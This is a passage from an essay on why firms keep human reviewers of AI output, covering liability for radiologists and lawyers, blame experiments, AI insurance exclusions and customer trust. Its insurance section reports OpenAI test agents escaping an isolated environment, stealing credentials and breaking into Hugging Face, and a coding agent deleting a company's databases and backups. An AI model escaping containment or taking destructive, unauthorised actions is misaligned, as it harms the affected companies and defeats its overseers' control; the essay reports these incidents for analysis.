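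The doctrine covers only failures to warn, so a patient may still be able to sue over a defective design. It protects a vendor only if the vendor gave the doctor an adequate warning. Courts have had few chances to decide how far it applies to AI software.

A hospital's liability depends heavily on whether the physician is an employee. Many American physicians work in hospitals as independent contractors, and a hospital is generally not vicariously liable for a contractor's malpractice. If software drafts the readings and a contracted radiologist signs them, the radiologist and their insurer may bear much of the loss, so s can be well above zero. Courts have limited this protection. Under a doctrine called apparent agency, the hospital is liable if the patient reasonably believed that the doctor worked for it, as patients easily can in an emergency department, where they don't choose their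 radiologist. The hospital is also liable for its own negligence, such as installing a bad system or giving radiologists too little time to check it.

Even when the loss does move, the hospital may not profit. Suppose contracted radiologists read 50,000 scans a year, 1% of the readings contain an error after review, and each error costs $400 on average, because few lead to a claim. If the radiologists' insurers pay 60% of the $200,000 total, B is $120,000. But the insurers will set premiums to cover that sum, and the radiologists will want fees that cover the premiums. If the fees rise by the full $120,000, the reviewer's cost, W, rises by as much as B and the hospital gains nothing. Moving blame is profitable only if whoever takes it charges too little for it, perhaps because they do not know how often the software is wrong.

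### Lawyers who sign what an AI wrote

Court filings are probably the best-documented example of licensed people answering for a machine's mistakes. A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal civil case certifies, under a procedural rule called Rule 11, that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its contents. Generative AI sometimes invents cases, and lawyers sometimes sign filings that cite them.

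Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-hallucinated material. It held 712 decisions worldwide in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,455 by mid-May 2026. On 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

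Many of the 2,184 entries don't involve a punished lawyer. People who represented themselves account for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587. Vaquill found that the database records a professional sanction in 116 of those 587 entries and a payment of more than a dollar in 158, with a median of $3,000. In *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, written for Maryland's bar association, Langham (2026) infers from the same database that judges have lost patience. But by Langham's own figures, the share of American instances in which courts imposed monetary sanctions fell from 19% (97 of 524) in 2025 to 9% (58 of 668) in the first seven months of 2026. Judges may still have been considering penalties in some of the 2026 cases.

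People who sign a document are at risk even if they relied on a respectable product. In one federal appeal that Vaquill describes, the lawyer had used a research tool from Westlaw, a long-established legal publisher, and the court answered that the risk of errors remains even with tools from trusted providers. *European Court of Human Rights bans lawyer over fake cases* (Legal Cheek, 2026) reports that the court barred a Romanian lawyer from representing clients before it for two years. France has no specific sanction for invented citations, but the law firm Morgan Lewis concludes in *The Risks of Hallucinations and Misuse of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that French lawyers' general duties of competence, diligence and prudence oblige them to verify AI output.

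It is less clear that the signature protects anyone else. *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a trademark dispute, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, in which 14 of the 60 cases in a defence lawyer's brief did not exist. He had run the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. The judge ordered him personally to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs, but by then she had entered a default judgment against his client because of what he had filed.

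Another New York lawyer came close to being a reviewer in name only. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* reports that he let other people use his court login to file papers he had not written, reviewed or authorised. The judge imposed a joint financial penalty on the lawyer and the client and referred the lawyer to the court's grievance committee.

Rule 11 also makes a law firm jointly responsible for violations by its partners, associates and employees unless the circumstances are exceptional. Bloomberg Government reports that a court ordered an Illinois law firm and one of its partners to pay a combined $59,500. EDRM, a professional organisation for electronic discovery, describes a California case in which a federal court sanctioned a supervising partner for citations that his associate had filed. The court held that a firm's failure to address citation checking implicates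 the whole firm.

Passing the blame down to a subordinate has worked badly too. Vaquill cites a Colorado lawyer who falsely blamed an intern and was suspended for a year and a day, though the disciplinary judge stayed most of the suspension. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal judge in Mississippi whose order contained an invented citation and declarations from people who did not exist. The judge's court said a law clerk had used AI and called the errors clerical, but the appeals court still took the case away from the judge.

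These cases are weak evidence about whether firms use signatories as shields, partly because the signatory is often a lawyer practising alone, who has nobody to pass the blame to. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases involving 129 law firms and other employers. Half of these firms and employers were lawyers practising alone, and another 39.5% had between 2 and 25 lawyers.

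### Experiments on blame

Court cases show who paid, but not what would have happened with a different reviewer or no reviewer. Experiments can vary one thing at a time, but they usually measure opinions or small sums of money.

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put people in groups of four. The first member could either give everyone five points or give nine each to themselves and a second member, leaving one each for the other two. The first member could also let the second member make this choice. One of the other two could then pay to reduce the other members' earnings. When the second member made the unfair choice, they received most of the punishment, and the first member received little despite earning just as much. Participants delegated more often when they could be punished, so avoiding blame was evidently one of their motives.

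That comes closer to showing intention than anything in the accident cases. But unlike a nominal reviewer, the second member was free to choose the fair split. Bartling and Fischbacher measure a person's responsibility by how much their action raised the probability of the unfair outcome, so a reviewer who could not have changed the decision bears almost no responsibility. A firm can therefore move blame onto a nominal reviewer only as long as outsiders believe the reviewer had real control. Elish's operators were blamed because of the same mistaken belief.

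*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 American adults judged a physician whose patient was harmed. An AI had recommended either the standard drug dose or an unusual one, and the physician had either followed or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged the physician who followed the advice more leniently than the one who rejected it. When it recommended the unusual dose, participants showed no comparable leniency toward the physician who rejected the advice and gave the standard dose.

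Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment about radiologists' liability, published in NEJM AI as *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. One group of 652 people read about a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and another group of 682 read about a missed lung cancer (AuntMinnie, *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*). AZmed, a company that sells radiology software, reports the results in *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50.0% of participants held the radiologist liable, compared with 72.9% when the AI had flagged it. For lung cancer, the figures were 63.5% and 78.7%. When participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, the share who held the radiologist liable for missing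 a flagged bleed fell to 48.8%.

Together, the two experiments suggest that a reviewer who cares mainly about blame should agree with the machine, because approving its mistake is safer than overruling it when it was right. Reviewers already tend to accept the output too readily, and fear of a lawsuit would make that worse, lowering the catch rate, c. Disclosing the false-alarm rate removes most of this pressure, so a firm that wants reviewers to disagree when they should could keep a good record of the software's errors.

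But accountability can also make people more careful. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* that people made fewer mistakes with an automated aid when the experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The difference may be that these people expected to answer for all their decisions, whereas a lawsuit concerns one that has already gone wrong.

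*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a later paper by the same research group, reports an experiment on whether the way a radiologist uses AI affects the blame. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The AI flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleed and caused irreversible brain damage. Half of the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that the radiologist had examined it both before and after seeing the result, and had reached the same wrong conclusion each time.

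According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, and 74 of 140 (53%) did when the radiologist read it twice. The error and the injury were the same in both versions. Bernstein told AJMC that reading twice takes radiology practices longer but should reduce their liability.

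Whether reading each scan twice is worth the money depends on how rare lawsuits are. Suppose a practice expects one trial of this kind for every 20,000 scans and pays $1 million whenever it loses. Cutting the chance of losing by 22 percentage points saves it $220,000 per trial, or $11 per scan, so reading twice saves money if the extra time costs less than $11 per scan. The real saving is probably smaller, because participants each read a short summary online without hearing witnesses or deliberating with other jurors, and many real claims settle before trial.

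In the retention condition, these experiments mostly measure how the reviewer's conduct changes the blame on the reviewer. None of them includes a comparison case in which jurors decide what the hospital should pay after using the software without a radiologist, so they can't provide a value for s.

### Which firms gain, and whether they mean to

A firm gains most from having a reviewer to blame when the reviewer is licensed, works for someone else and does not charge for the risk. Contracted radiologists at a hospital can fit this description, as can an outside accountant who certifies a company's figures. Software vendors gain when their customers employ the reviewers. An insurer that employs its own adjusters, as in Project Nemo, saves little or nothing in compensation. It might protect its reputation if customers direct their anger at a careless employee, or avoid punitive damages if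 a court does not trace the fault to management.

A manager who wants protection from blame could keep a reviewer for a while even when A + B + I + R is less than W, although competition from firms that cut costs would make this harder to sustain.

None of this evidence shows that firms keep reviewers in order to have someone to blame. The accidents and court cases show that blame sometimes lands on the person nearest the machine. In laboratory experiments, people do delegate to avoid punishment, but they are individuals handing over their own decisions, whereas a company hires someone to check its software. To settle the question, a study would need internal company documents, or data on firms that changed how they review decisions after a change in liability law.

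Some hospitals may soon plan for blame more openly. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* quotes a comment on the double-reading experiment addressed to people deciding whether a hospital should buy an AI product. But the advice from the experiment is for radiologists to do more work, and the earlier mammography research suggests that they can miss fewer cancers if they look at the image before seeing the software's marks. A hospital that followed the advice only to protect itself from lawsuits might also catch more errors.

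A firm can also end up keeping reviewers because they take the blame, without having planned it. If a hospital drops its contracted radiologists and its legal costs go up, it has a reason to bring them back, even if nobody there thinks of the radiologists as people to blame.

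## Do insurers make firms keep a human reviewer?

When a contracted radiologist takes the blame for an error, a malpractice insurer usually pays most of the cost. Insurers therefore have a stake in how firms check their AI. They could reward a firm for keeping a reviewer by charging it less or by covering losses they would otherwise refuse. The insurance gain, I, is the value of that reward to the firm. AI Central's *The coverage gap* argues that insurers could regulate AI faster than any government. But most AI terms insurers have published so far don't depend on whether a person checked the work.

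### How a policy reaches the firm's staffing

A liability policy pays what the policyholder owes to other people because of events the policy describes. Most businesses carry a commercial general liability (CGL) policy, which covers accidental bodily injury and property damage, along with "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Professional liability policies, also called errors and omissions (E&O) policies, cover mistakes in the policyholder's professional work. Malpractice insurance is the version for doctors. Exclusions remove some losses from cover, and conditions set out what the policyholder must do to keep it.

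Most policies last a year, so the insurer can change the terms at each renewal. An underwriter, who decides whether to accept a customer and at what price, first asks the firm about its business. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, who write for the law firm Slaughter and May, report that professional liability underwriters have begun to send questionnaires about acceptable-use policies, staff training and human-in-the-loop protocols. They expect the answers to influence premiums more and more. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* reports that insurers are beginning to distinguish AI under meaningful human oversight from systems that run with little or none. It suggests that insurers ask whether a named person is accountable for each autonomous system.

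These questions give a firm some reason to keep a reviewer, but the answers mostly show that a protocol exists. An underwriter can't tell from a form whether the reviewer catches a third of the errors or none. But a National Law Review article on healthcare warns that a firm that describes its use of AI inaccurately may give the insurer grounds for rescission, which means cancelling the policy as if it had never existed. A firm that claims to check every output therefore needs someone who does check it, even if that person misses most of the errors.

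The policy's wording matters more than the questionnaire. An insurer can refuse to cover any loss connected with AI, agree to cover the AI's own mistakes, or make human review a condition of cover by insuring only work that a professional has reviewed.

### Exclusions that apply whoever checked the work

The American insurer W. R. Berkley wrote one of the broadest AI exclusions, which it calls "absolute". According to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, Berkley intended it for E&O policies, fiduciary policies, and directors' and officers' (D&O) policies, which cover claims against a company's leaders. It excludes claims arising out of anybody's development or use of AI, whether proven or merely alleged, so it can apply even when someone other than the policyholder used the AI.

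Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* quotes Berkley's definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That would include decades-old mammography software and credit scores as well as chatbots.

This wording applies whether or not a person approved the output. If an accountant checks every figure that an AI drafts and a client sues over one of them, the insurer can still refuse the claim. Hamilton Select, another insurer, has a professional liability exclusion for claims "in any way involving" the policyholder's use of generative AI, which also applies regardless of human review.

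In *What construction companies should know*, the broker Gallagher describes how a similar exclusion in general liability policies might apply. If an AI-assisted drawing contains an error that contributes to a structural failure, the insurer may argue that the loss arose out of generative AI and refuse to pay, even if the project's staff reviewed and approved the drawing.

An exclusion like this can still make a reviewer worth more to the firm, because the firm now bears losses that the insurer used to pay. Suppose a firm makes 10,000 decisions a year, an error costs $2,000 on average, and a reviewer cuts the error rate from 5% to 3.5%. The reviewer prevents 150 errors a year, which would have cost $300,000. If the insurer pays 80% of such losses, the firm saves only $60,000, ignoring any effect on its premiums, so it loses money on a reviewer who costs $100,000 a year. Under an AI exclusion,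 the firm saves the full $300,000. The insurance gain is zero in both cases, but the exclusion makes the accuracy gain, A, five times as large.

This helps only reviewers who catch errors. It may also make blame harder to shift, because a contracted radiologist whose own policy excludes AI has much less money to pay a claim. The firm could also stop using AI for the work, or carry the risk through a captive, an insurance company it owns.

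Courts have not yet settled how far these exclusions reach. "Arising out of" is a loose phrase, and the National Law Review points out that an insurer need not show that AI was the only cause of the loss. But courts generally interpret exclusions narrowly and read ambiguous wording against the insurer that drafted it. A definition broad enough to include predictive text gives a policyholder's lawyers an argument against the exclusion.

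### What the January 2026 forms exclude, and who uses them

Most American insurers borrow standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 three optional ISO endorsements, which are amendments that an insurer can attach to a policy, took effect for general liability cover. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the trade association of independent insurance agents, describes them:

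| Form | What it excludes when the loss arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the separate cover for products and completed work |

All three define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, with "the ability to create content or responses". Software that only marks a spot on a mammogram arguably falls outside this definition, but it does fall under Berkley's.

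The forms matter less to most reviewed decisions than the publicity suggests. A hospital's general liability policy already excludes professional services, such as reading scans. General liability also doesn't normally cover purely financial harm, such as the extra fare that Air Canada's chatbot cost Jake Moffatt. The forms are more relevant to a builder whose AI-assisted drawing leads to an injury, or a retailer whose chatbot defames a competitor.

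By late 2026 many insurers had permission to use the forms, but it is much less clear how many were using them. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance, counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026. Of these, 2,369 were in force, compared with none in mid-2025. Monthly supporting filings had peaked at 413 in February. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) adds that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had each filed to use the ISO forms or their own equivalents by April. That title overstates the evidence, because Trades Coverage counted filings with regulators, and one filing can apply to many policies or to none.

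Other filing data come from Insuraviews, a company that analyses insurers' submissions to state regulators. According to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the trade association Big "I", seven insurers made over 60% of the generative AI filings in the first months of the year, and about 40% of the exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a firm's main policy runs out. Regulators rejected fewer than 1%, mostly for overbroad wording or missing definitions. Big "I" also explains that an insurer may file a form as a "back-pocket tool" and apply it only to risky customers, or never.

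AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, did not know in July 2026 how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed for the article, expects rapid adoption but notes that broad exclusions make a policy less attractive, so some insurers may cover AI for an extra premium instead. George Lewin-Smith expected 95% of insurers to adopt the exclusions immediately, but his prediction deserves more caution because he co-founded Testudo, which sells AI insurance that could replace the excluded cover.

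Darryl Smith, a partner at the law firm Clyde & Co, says in *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* that the 2026 renewals will give the first real indication of how widely insurers intend to use AI exclusions.

### Cover that depends on a person's work

The clearest claim that insurers require human review comes from radiology. Works in Progress reports that standard malpractice contracts now often limit cover to interpretations "reviewed and authenticated by a licensed physician", and pay nothing for diagnoses that software generates alone. A hospital with such a policy would have no cover for any reading that a radiologist had not signed. In the retention condition, the insurance term I would then be large enough to keep the radiologist even if the software read scans well without help.

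However, the article names no insurer or policy that uses this wording, so it is weak evidence of how common the requirement is. It also mentions Berkley's absolute exclusion, but Berkley designed that for other types of policy, and a radiologist's signature would not secure coverage under its wording anyway.

Malpractice insurers have described a milder position. Deepika Srivastava, chief operating officer of The Doctors Company, told Medical Economics (2025) that her company had no AI exclusion and would still defend a physician if AI played a role in a claim. She also said some competitors were introducing special terms for practices that rely heavily on AI. Curi, which also insures physicians, tells them in *AI Scribes* (2024) that notes written by AI scribes, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note, "MUST BE REVIEWED" in all cases. The malpractice insurer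 CRICO (2025) advises clinicians to record when and how they use AI recommendations, and why they decided as they did. Curi and CRICO present this as advice on managing risk, and a doctor who ignores it does not necessarily lose cover.

Ordinary professional liability wording may require a reviewer without mentioning one. These policies cover the policyholder's errors, omissions and breaches of duty in its professional services. The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026) warns that an insurer may argue that a professional who relied on AI output without any supervision never rendered a "professional service". Chubb, an insurer, tells its customers to check carefully whether an AI-generated error falls within that term.

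The healthcare article in the National Law Review illustrates this with a hypothetical AI scribe that invents a critical detail. If the physician reads the note without noticing the error and the patient dies after a misdiagnosis, this is an ordinary malpractice claim, and the physician's professional policy should pay. But if nobody reads the note before it goes into a prescription order, or before it makes the emergency department's software send the patient to the wrong place, it is no longer clear that the policy covers the same harm.

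The hospital's other policies may not fill the gap. General liability insurance excludes professional services. Cyber insurance is for data breaches and network security failures, though its wording varies widely. The scribe's vendor probably has an E&O policy that covers software mistakes, but its contract with the hospital may cap what the hospital can recover.

EPIC Brokers (2026) describes a similar problem that arises when an AI-drafted note leads a hospital to overbill. The hospital's E&O insurer may argue that the error was a technology failure, or that it was clinical and belongs under the malpractice policy.

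In the scribe example, the physician's failure to notice the mistake makes the loss easier to insure, because the policy covers that kind of carelessness. A reviewer who catches no mistakes can therefore still help the hospital get its losses covered. But the Hamilton Select exclusion would remove the cover even if the physician had read the note, and an insurer that found out nobody ever read the notes could still argue that no professional service took place. To benefit, the hospital needs a reviewer who actually reads the notes, even if they miss mistakes.

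### The Hugging Face attack as a test of the wording

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Mondaq's account says the agents stole login credentials and reached the open internet because this was the most efficient way to complete their task. Nobody had told them to do this. Hugging Face said it had contained the breach. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* says that this incident and similar ones at other developers caused no reported damage, so the insurance questions raised by such incidents are still mostly hypothetical.

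Coverage is clearer for the victim of an intrusion. The law firm Stewarts explains in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) that typical cyber policies cover unauthorised access to the policyholder's systems, whether the intruder is a person or a program. Few cyber insurers had adopted AI exclusions that would change this.

The operator of the agents has a harder time getting cover. Its own cyber policy may cover a "system failure", but an agent that attacks somebody else's network is not obviously a failure of the operator's systems. Its E&O policy generally requires a wrongful act, and according to Stewarts, an agent having "gone rogue" is unlikely to be enough. The claimant has to show that the operator was careless in guarding against, limiting or handling the breach.

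Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had hijacked user accounts and probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities as early as May, nearly two months before the attack. A claimant could argue that reasonable monitoring would have found this in time. If that were true, the operator would be more likely to owe damages and more likely to have insurance cover for them. However, insurers commonly exclude problems the policyholder already knew about when it bought the policy.

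Many policies also exclude intentional acts. The agents planned the break-in, so in that sense it was intentional, but OpenAI had neither authorised nor expected it. Stewarts thinks courts should start from the view that intent is a state of the human mind, and shouldn't treat an agent's plan as the company's intent. A court would still have to examine what people told the agents to do and how they supervised them.

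The insurer and the operator would also have to agree on how many events took place. Suppose a policy has a limit of $10 million and a deductible of $1 million per event, and an attack costs 50 companies $500,000 each. If the attack is one event, the insurer pays the full $10 million. If it is 50 events, each loss is smaller than the deductible and the insurer pays nothing.

A reviewer who had to approve every action could hardly have kept up with the agents, which change their approach faster than people can respond. An insurer worried about such an attack would probably care more about monitoring and access controls, such as limits on which systems an agent can reach, than about human review.

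In other cases, a person's approval could clearly have made a difference. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases and backups of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* notes that the agent used a valid access token, so there was no intruder and a cyber policy might not apply. Jenny Soubra of Verisk told Reuters that some insurers are also discussing an exclusion for costly decisions by an agent that acts as designed. If insurers adopted it, a firm that let agents make such decisions alone would bear the loss, and might find it cheaper to have a person approve deletions.

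### Why insurers worry about one mistake made everywhere

Insurance works best when losses are independent. If 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of a claim in a given year, and their claims are unrelated, the insurer expects about 10 claims and will rarely see more than 20. It can therefore set the premium slightly above the average loss per hospital and hold a modest reserve.

AI can make claims arrive together, because many customers use the same few models. An error in one of them could cause a correlated loss, meaning many claims at once from a single fault. If n customers each have a probability q of making a claim, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the number of claims is

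Variance = nq(1 − q)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For the 1,000 hospitals, the standard deviation is about 3 claims when the correlation ρ is zero. When ρ is only 0.05, it rises to about 22, although the expected number is still 10. If the software becomes ten times as reliable, the expected number drops to 1 but the standard deviation only drops to about 7. A low average error rate therefore lowers the price of cover, but the insurer still has to hold capital for a year in which hundreds of hospitals claim together.

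Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, quoted by AI Central, thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. He worries about a failure in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once. In *Agentic AI and the law*, Artzt and deVadoss compare this risk to nuclear power, for which no insurer in the 1950s would provide unlimited liability cover. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited the industry's liability and added government backing.

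Works in Progress reports a similar worry among malpractice insurers. They see software as more likely than a human clinician to lead to catastrophic payouts, because one broken algorithm can harm many patients. By contrast, radiologists at different hospitals mostly make different mistakes.

Reviewers only partly reduce this risk. If a fault affected all 1,000 hospitals, and physicians caught a third of the errors, as the physicians using CORA did, about 670 hospitals would still have a claim. Reviewers would do more good if a few noticed the pattern and told the vendor, which could then withdraw the model. A firm could get much of that benefit by having people check a sample of cases.

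Insurers have simpler ways to limit their AI losses than requiring firms to keep a human reviewer. They can set a sublimit, a lower maximum payout for one kind of claim. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a firm with $5 million of cyber cover that could collect only $500,000 on an AI claim. Some insurers go further and exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers.

### Policies that cover the AI itself

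Some insurers exclude AI from their policies, while others sell cover for it. Phil Dawson of the specialist insurer Armilla says in Newsmax that advanced AI is largely meant to replace human assistance and oversight in decisions, and that this challenges the logic of existing insurance. He describes a commercial property firm that tried to insure its AI agent as a regular employee and had to buy a special policy instead.

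Armilla tests a model for vulnerabilities before covering it, and assesses whether the customer's risk management meets international standards. It declines to cover anything related to medical diagnosis, or applications that focus on mental health. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, covers companies that build or use models. Its head of AI insurance, Michael von Gablenz, accepts that no technical method can fully prevent a model from making errors.

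Testudo, which sells through the Lloyd's of London market, covers financial losses, injuries and property damage caused by AI output, along with defamation, copyright claims and accidental disclosure of data. It planned to decline companies that develop or substantially modify generative AI, and to focus on those that integrate a vendor's system. Testudo also promised not to conduct invasive audits, so it probably doesn't measure how well a customer's reviewers work.

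Neither Newsmax's account of Armilla and Munich Re nor the Big "I"'s account of Testudo mentions a requirement for human review. Armilla checks risk management, so it could still ask about oversight, and a customer with a good reviewer might get a better price. But if an insurer agrees to pay for the AI's own mistakes, the firm can claim without a human error, so wide use of these policies would weaken one insurance reason to keep people in decisions. For AI that prescribes drugs or drives cars, the terms also depend on who accepts liability.

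So far the market is small. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* describes such products as early and not yet widely adopted. The Deloitte Center for Financial Services, cited by Newsmax, projects up to $4.8 billion a year in premiums by 2032, compared with nearly $15 billion for cyber insurance in 2025. Armilla also refuses to cover medical diagnosis, the field with the best evidence on human reviewers.

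### The earlier shift in cyber insurance

Many AI losses have been covered only because policies did not mention AI. Lawyers often compare this with "silent cyber", the cover for hacking losses that older policies provided in the same way. Insurers collected no premium for the hacking risk, so they began to exclude it and sold separate cyber policies. Bloomberg Government's *Policyholders Should Negotiate to Limit AI Exclusions at Renewal* observes that insurers usually respond to a new risk with broad exclusions and adjust them over time.

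When ISO addressed cyber risk in general liability policies, though, firms could already buy separate cyber insurance. According to Rosanes, no admitted product, meaning one from a state-licensed insurer, replaces the cover that the generative AI exclusions remove. Many cyber insurers have confirmed that they cover attacks that use AI, while some D&O and E&O insurers have moved towards absolute AI exclusions.

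Cyber insurance also suggests how insurers might come to require reviewers. After heavy losses to ransomware around 2020, many insurers refused to cover firms that did not use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. That control was easy to verify and made a break-in less likely. Human review is harder to verify, and its benefit varies much more. The Insuraviews analysts expect some AI exclusions to make exceptions for AI use that the firm discloses and can audit. A firm could probably meet such a requirement with good logs and testing, for less than it would cost to have a person review every case.

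### Have insurance terms changed anyone's staffing?

There is almost no direct evidence that insurers have made firms keep a human reviewer. The filing counts show what insurers may do. The lawyers and brokers who discuss the filings advise companies on insurance, and they don't document any firm that hired, kept or dismissed a reviewer because of its policy. The questionnaires that Francis-Pike and colleagues describe are better evidence that insurers care about review, but they don't show how much a firm saves by giving the answer insurers prefer.

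In US radiology, insurance could be the deciding reason to keep a human reviewer only for the few tools that regulators have cleared to work alone. Most radiology software is only an assistive tool, and the Food and Drug Administration requires a licensed physician to read the scan when such a tool is used, so the hospital would have to keep the radiologist even if its insurer did not require one. Works in Progress makes the strongest argument that insurance has an effect, writing that hospitals cannot risk letting algorithms sign reports without malpractice cover. The same article lists billing and credentialing rules as further obstacles to using tools that work alone.

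The ISO forms had been available for less than a year by late 2026, so even a strong effect on staffing might not have appeared yet. Insurance could have an indirect effect sooner, through advice like Gallagher's. It advises construction companies to set expectations for human review and documentation, because clear governance can reduce uncertainty when a claim arises. But in Gallagher's own example, the insurer may still refuse to pay a claim over a drawing that staff had approved. A company that followed the advice might therefore add reviewers because of its insurance without gaining any cover.

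## Do customers reward firms for keeping people?

A construction company that adds human reviewers to please its insurer may get no extra cover for doing so, but its customers might still like the human review. Even a weak preference could produce a substantial gain, R. If a firm has 100,000 customers who each bring in $50 of profit a year, and having a person involved stops 1% of them from leaving, R is $50,000 a year.

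Customers could produce this gain in two ways. Some may always prefer a person, even if the machine has never let them down. Others may be content with a machine until it makes a mistake, then punish the firm more than they would for the same mistake by a person. A firm loses some business after any serious error, and L, the average loss per error, already includes that loss. R includes only the additional business it loses because customers believe that no person was involved.

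### Betting on a person or a model

The best-known experiments mostly concern how people react to mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which a total of 2,367 people chose whether their bonus would depend on a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. Three of the studies involved predicting how well business-school applicants had gone on to do, and the other two involved ranking US states by number of airline passengers. Before choosing, some participants watched the model make forecasts and saw how far off it was. Others saw a person's forecasts, both or neither.

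The model was more accurate than people every time. People made 15–29% more error when forecasting students' success and nearly twice as much when ranking states. But in all four studies that varied what participants saw first, those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it. Even people who had seen it beat the human forecaster were less likely to do so, although in one of the four studies their difference could have been due to chance.

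Seeing mistakes lowered participants' confidence in the model more than their confidence in people. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among participants who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. Participants who had made forecasts and seen their own errors, which were larger than the model's, were about as confident in themselves as those who had not.

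These results give little support to the idea that customers always want a person. Participants who had not seen the model perform were more confident in it than in the human forecaster. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) likewise found that people gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

Customers may also be less averse to algorithms than professionals are. In one study by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants chose between betting on a model and betting on a stranger, which is closer to a customer's position. They bet on the model more often than people who chose between the model and their own forecasts. The two groups were in separate experiments, so the comparison is only suggestive.

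The same team's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A firm can offer its customers something similar by letting them appeal or ask for a person, which costs much less than having someone review every decision. However, the people in these experiments adjusted the forecasts themselves, while a customer who appeals has to rely on someone else to change the decision.

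*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong, Fang and Qu, 2019) measured purchases rather than laboratory bets. A financial company called more than 6,200 customers with a sales offer, using a chatbot for some and a human caller for others, assigned at random. When the chatbot did not reveal what it was, it sold as much as proficient salespeople and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it said at the start of the call that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

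This very large effect on revenue came from the label alone, since the chatbot was equally competent in both cases. But many people hang up on unexpected automated sales calls, and they may feel differently about a machine that settles a claim they want paid. The experiment also compared a machine with a person, so it can't show what customers would pay for a person who checks the machine's work.

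### Telling customers about the AI

Firms that keep a human reviewer often advertise it, but to benefit they have to tell customers that they use AI, which can itself reduce trust. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he or she used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less if their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

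Schilke and Reimann also tried softer disclosures, including one saying that a person had reviewed the AI's output. Trust still fell compared with saying nothing about AI. A firm therefore can't count on a reviewer to cancel out customers' distrust of AI, but this doesn't show that R is zero. To value a reviewer, a firm that discloses its AI would need to compare "AI, checked by a person" with "AI, checked by nobody", and Ober does not give that comparison.

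News readers seem to be more tolerant. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of how much detail newspapers should give about the use of AI in their articles, concludes that only some disclosures reduce trust. It describes a trade-off between readers' wish for transparency and their trust in AI-assisted news.

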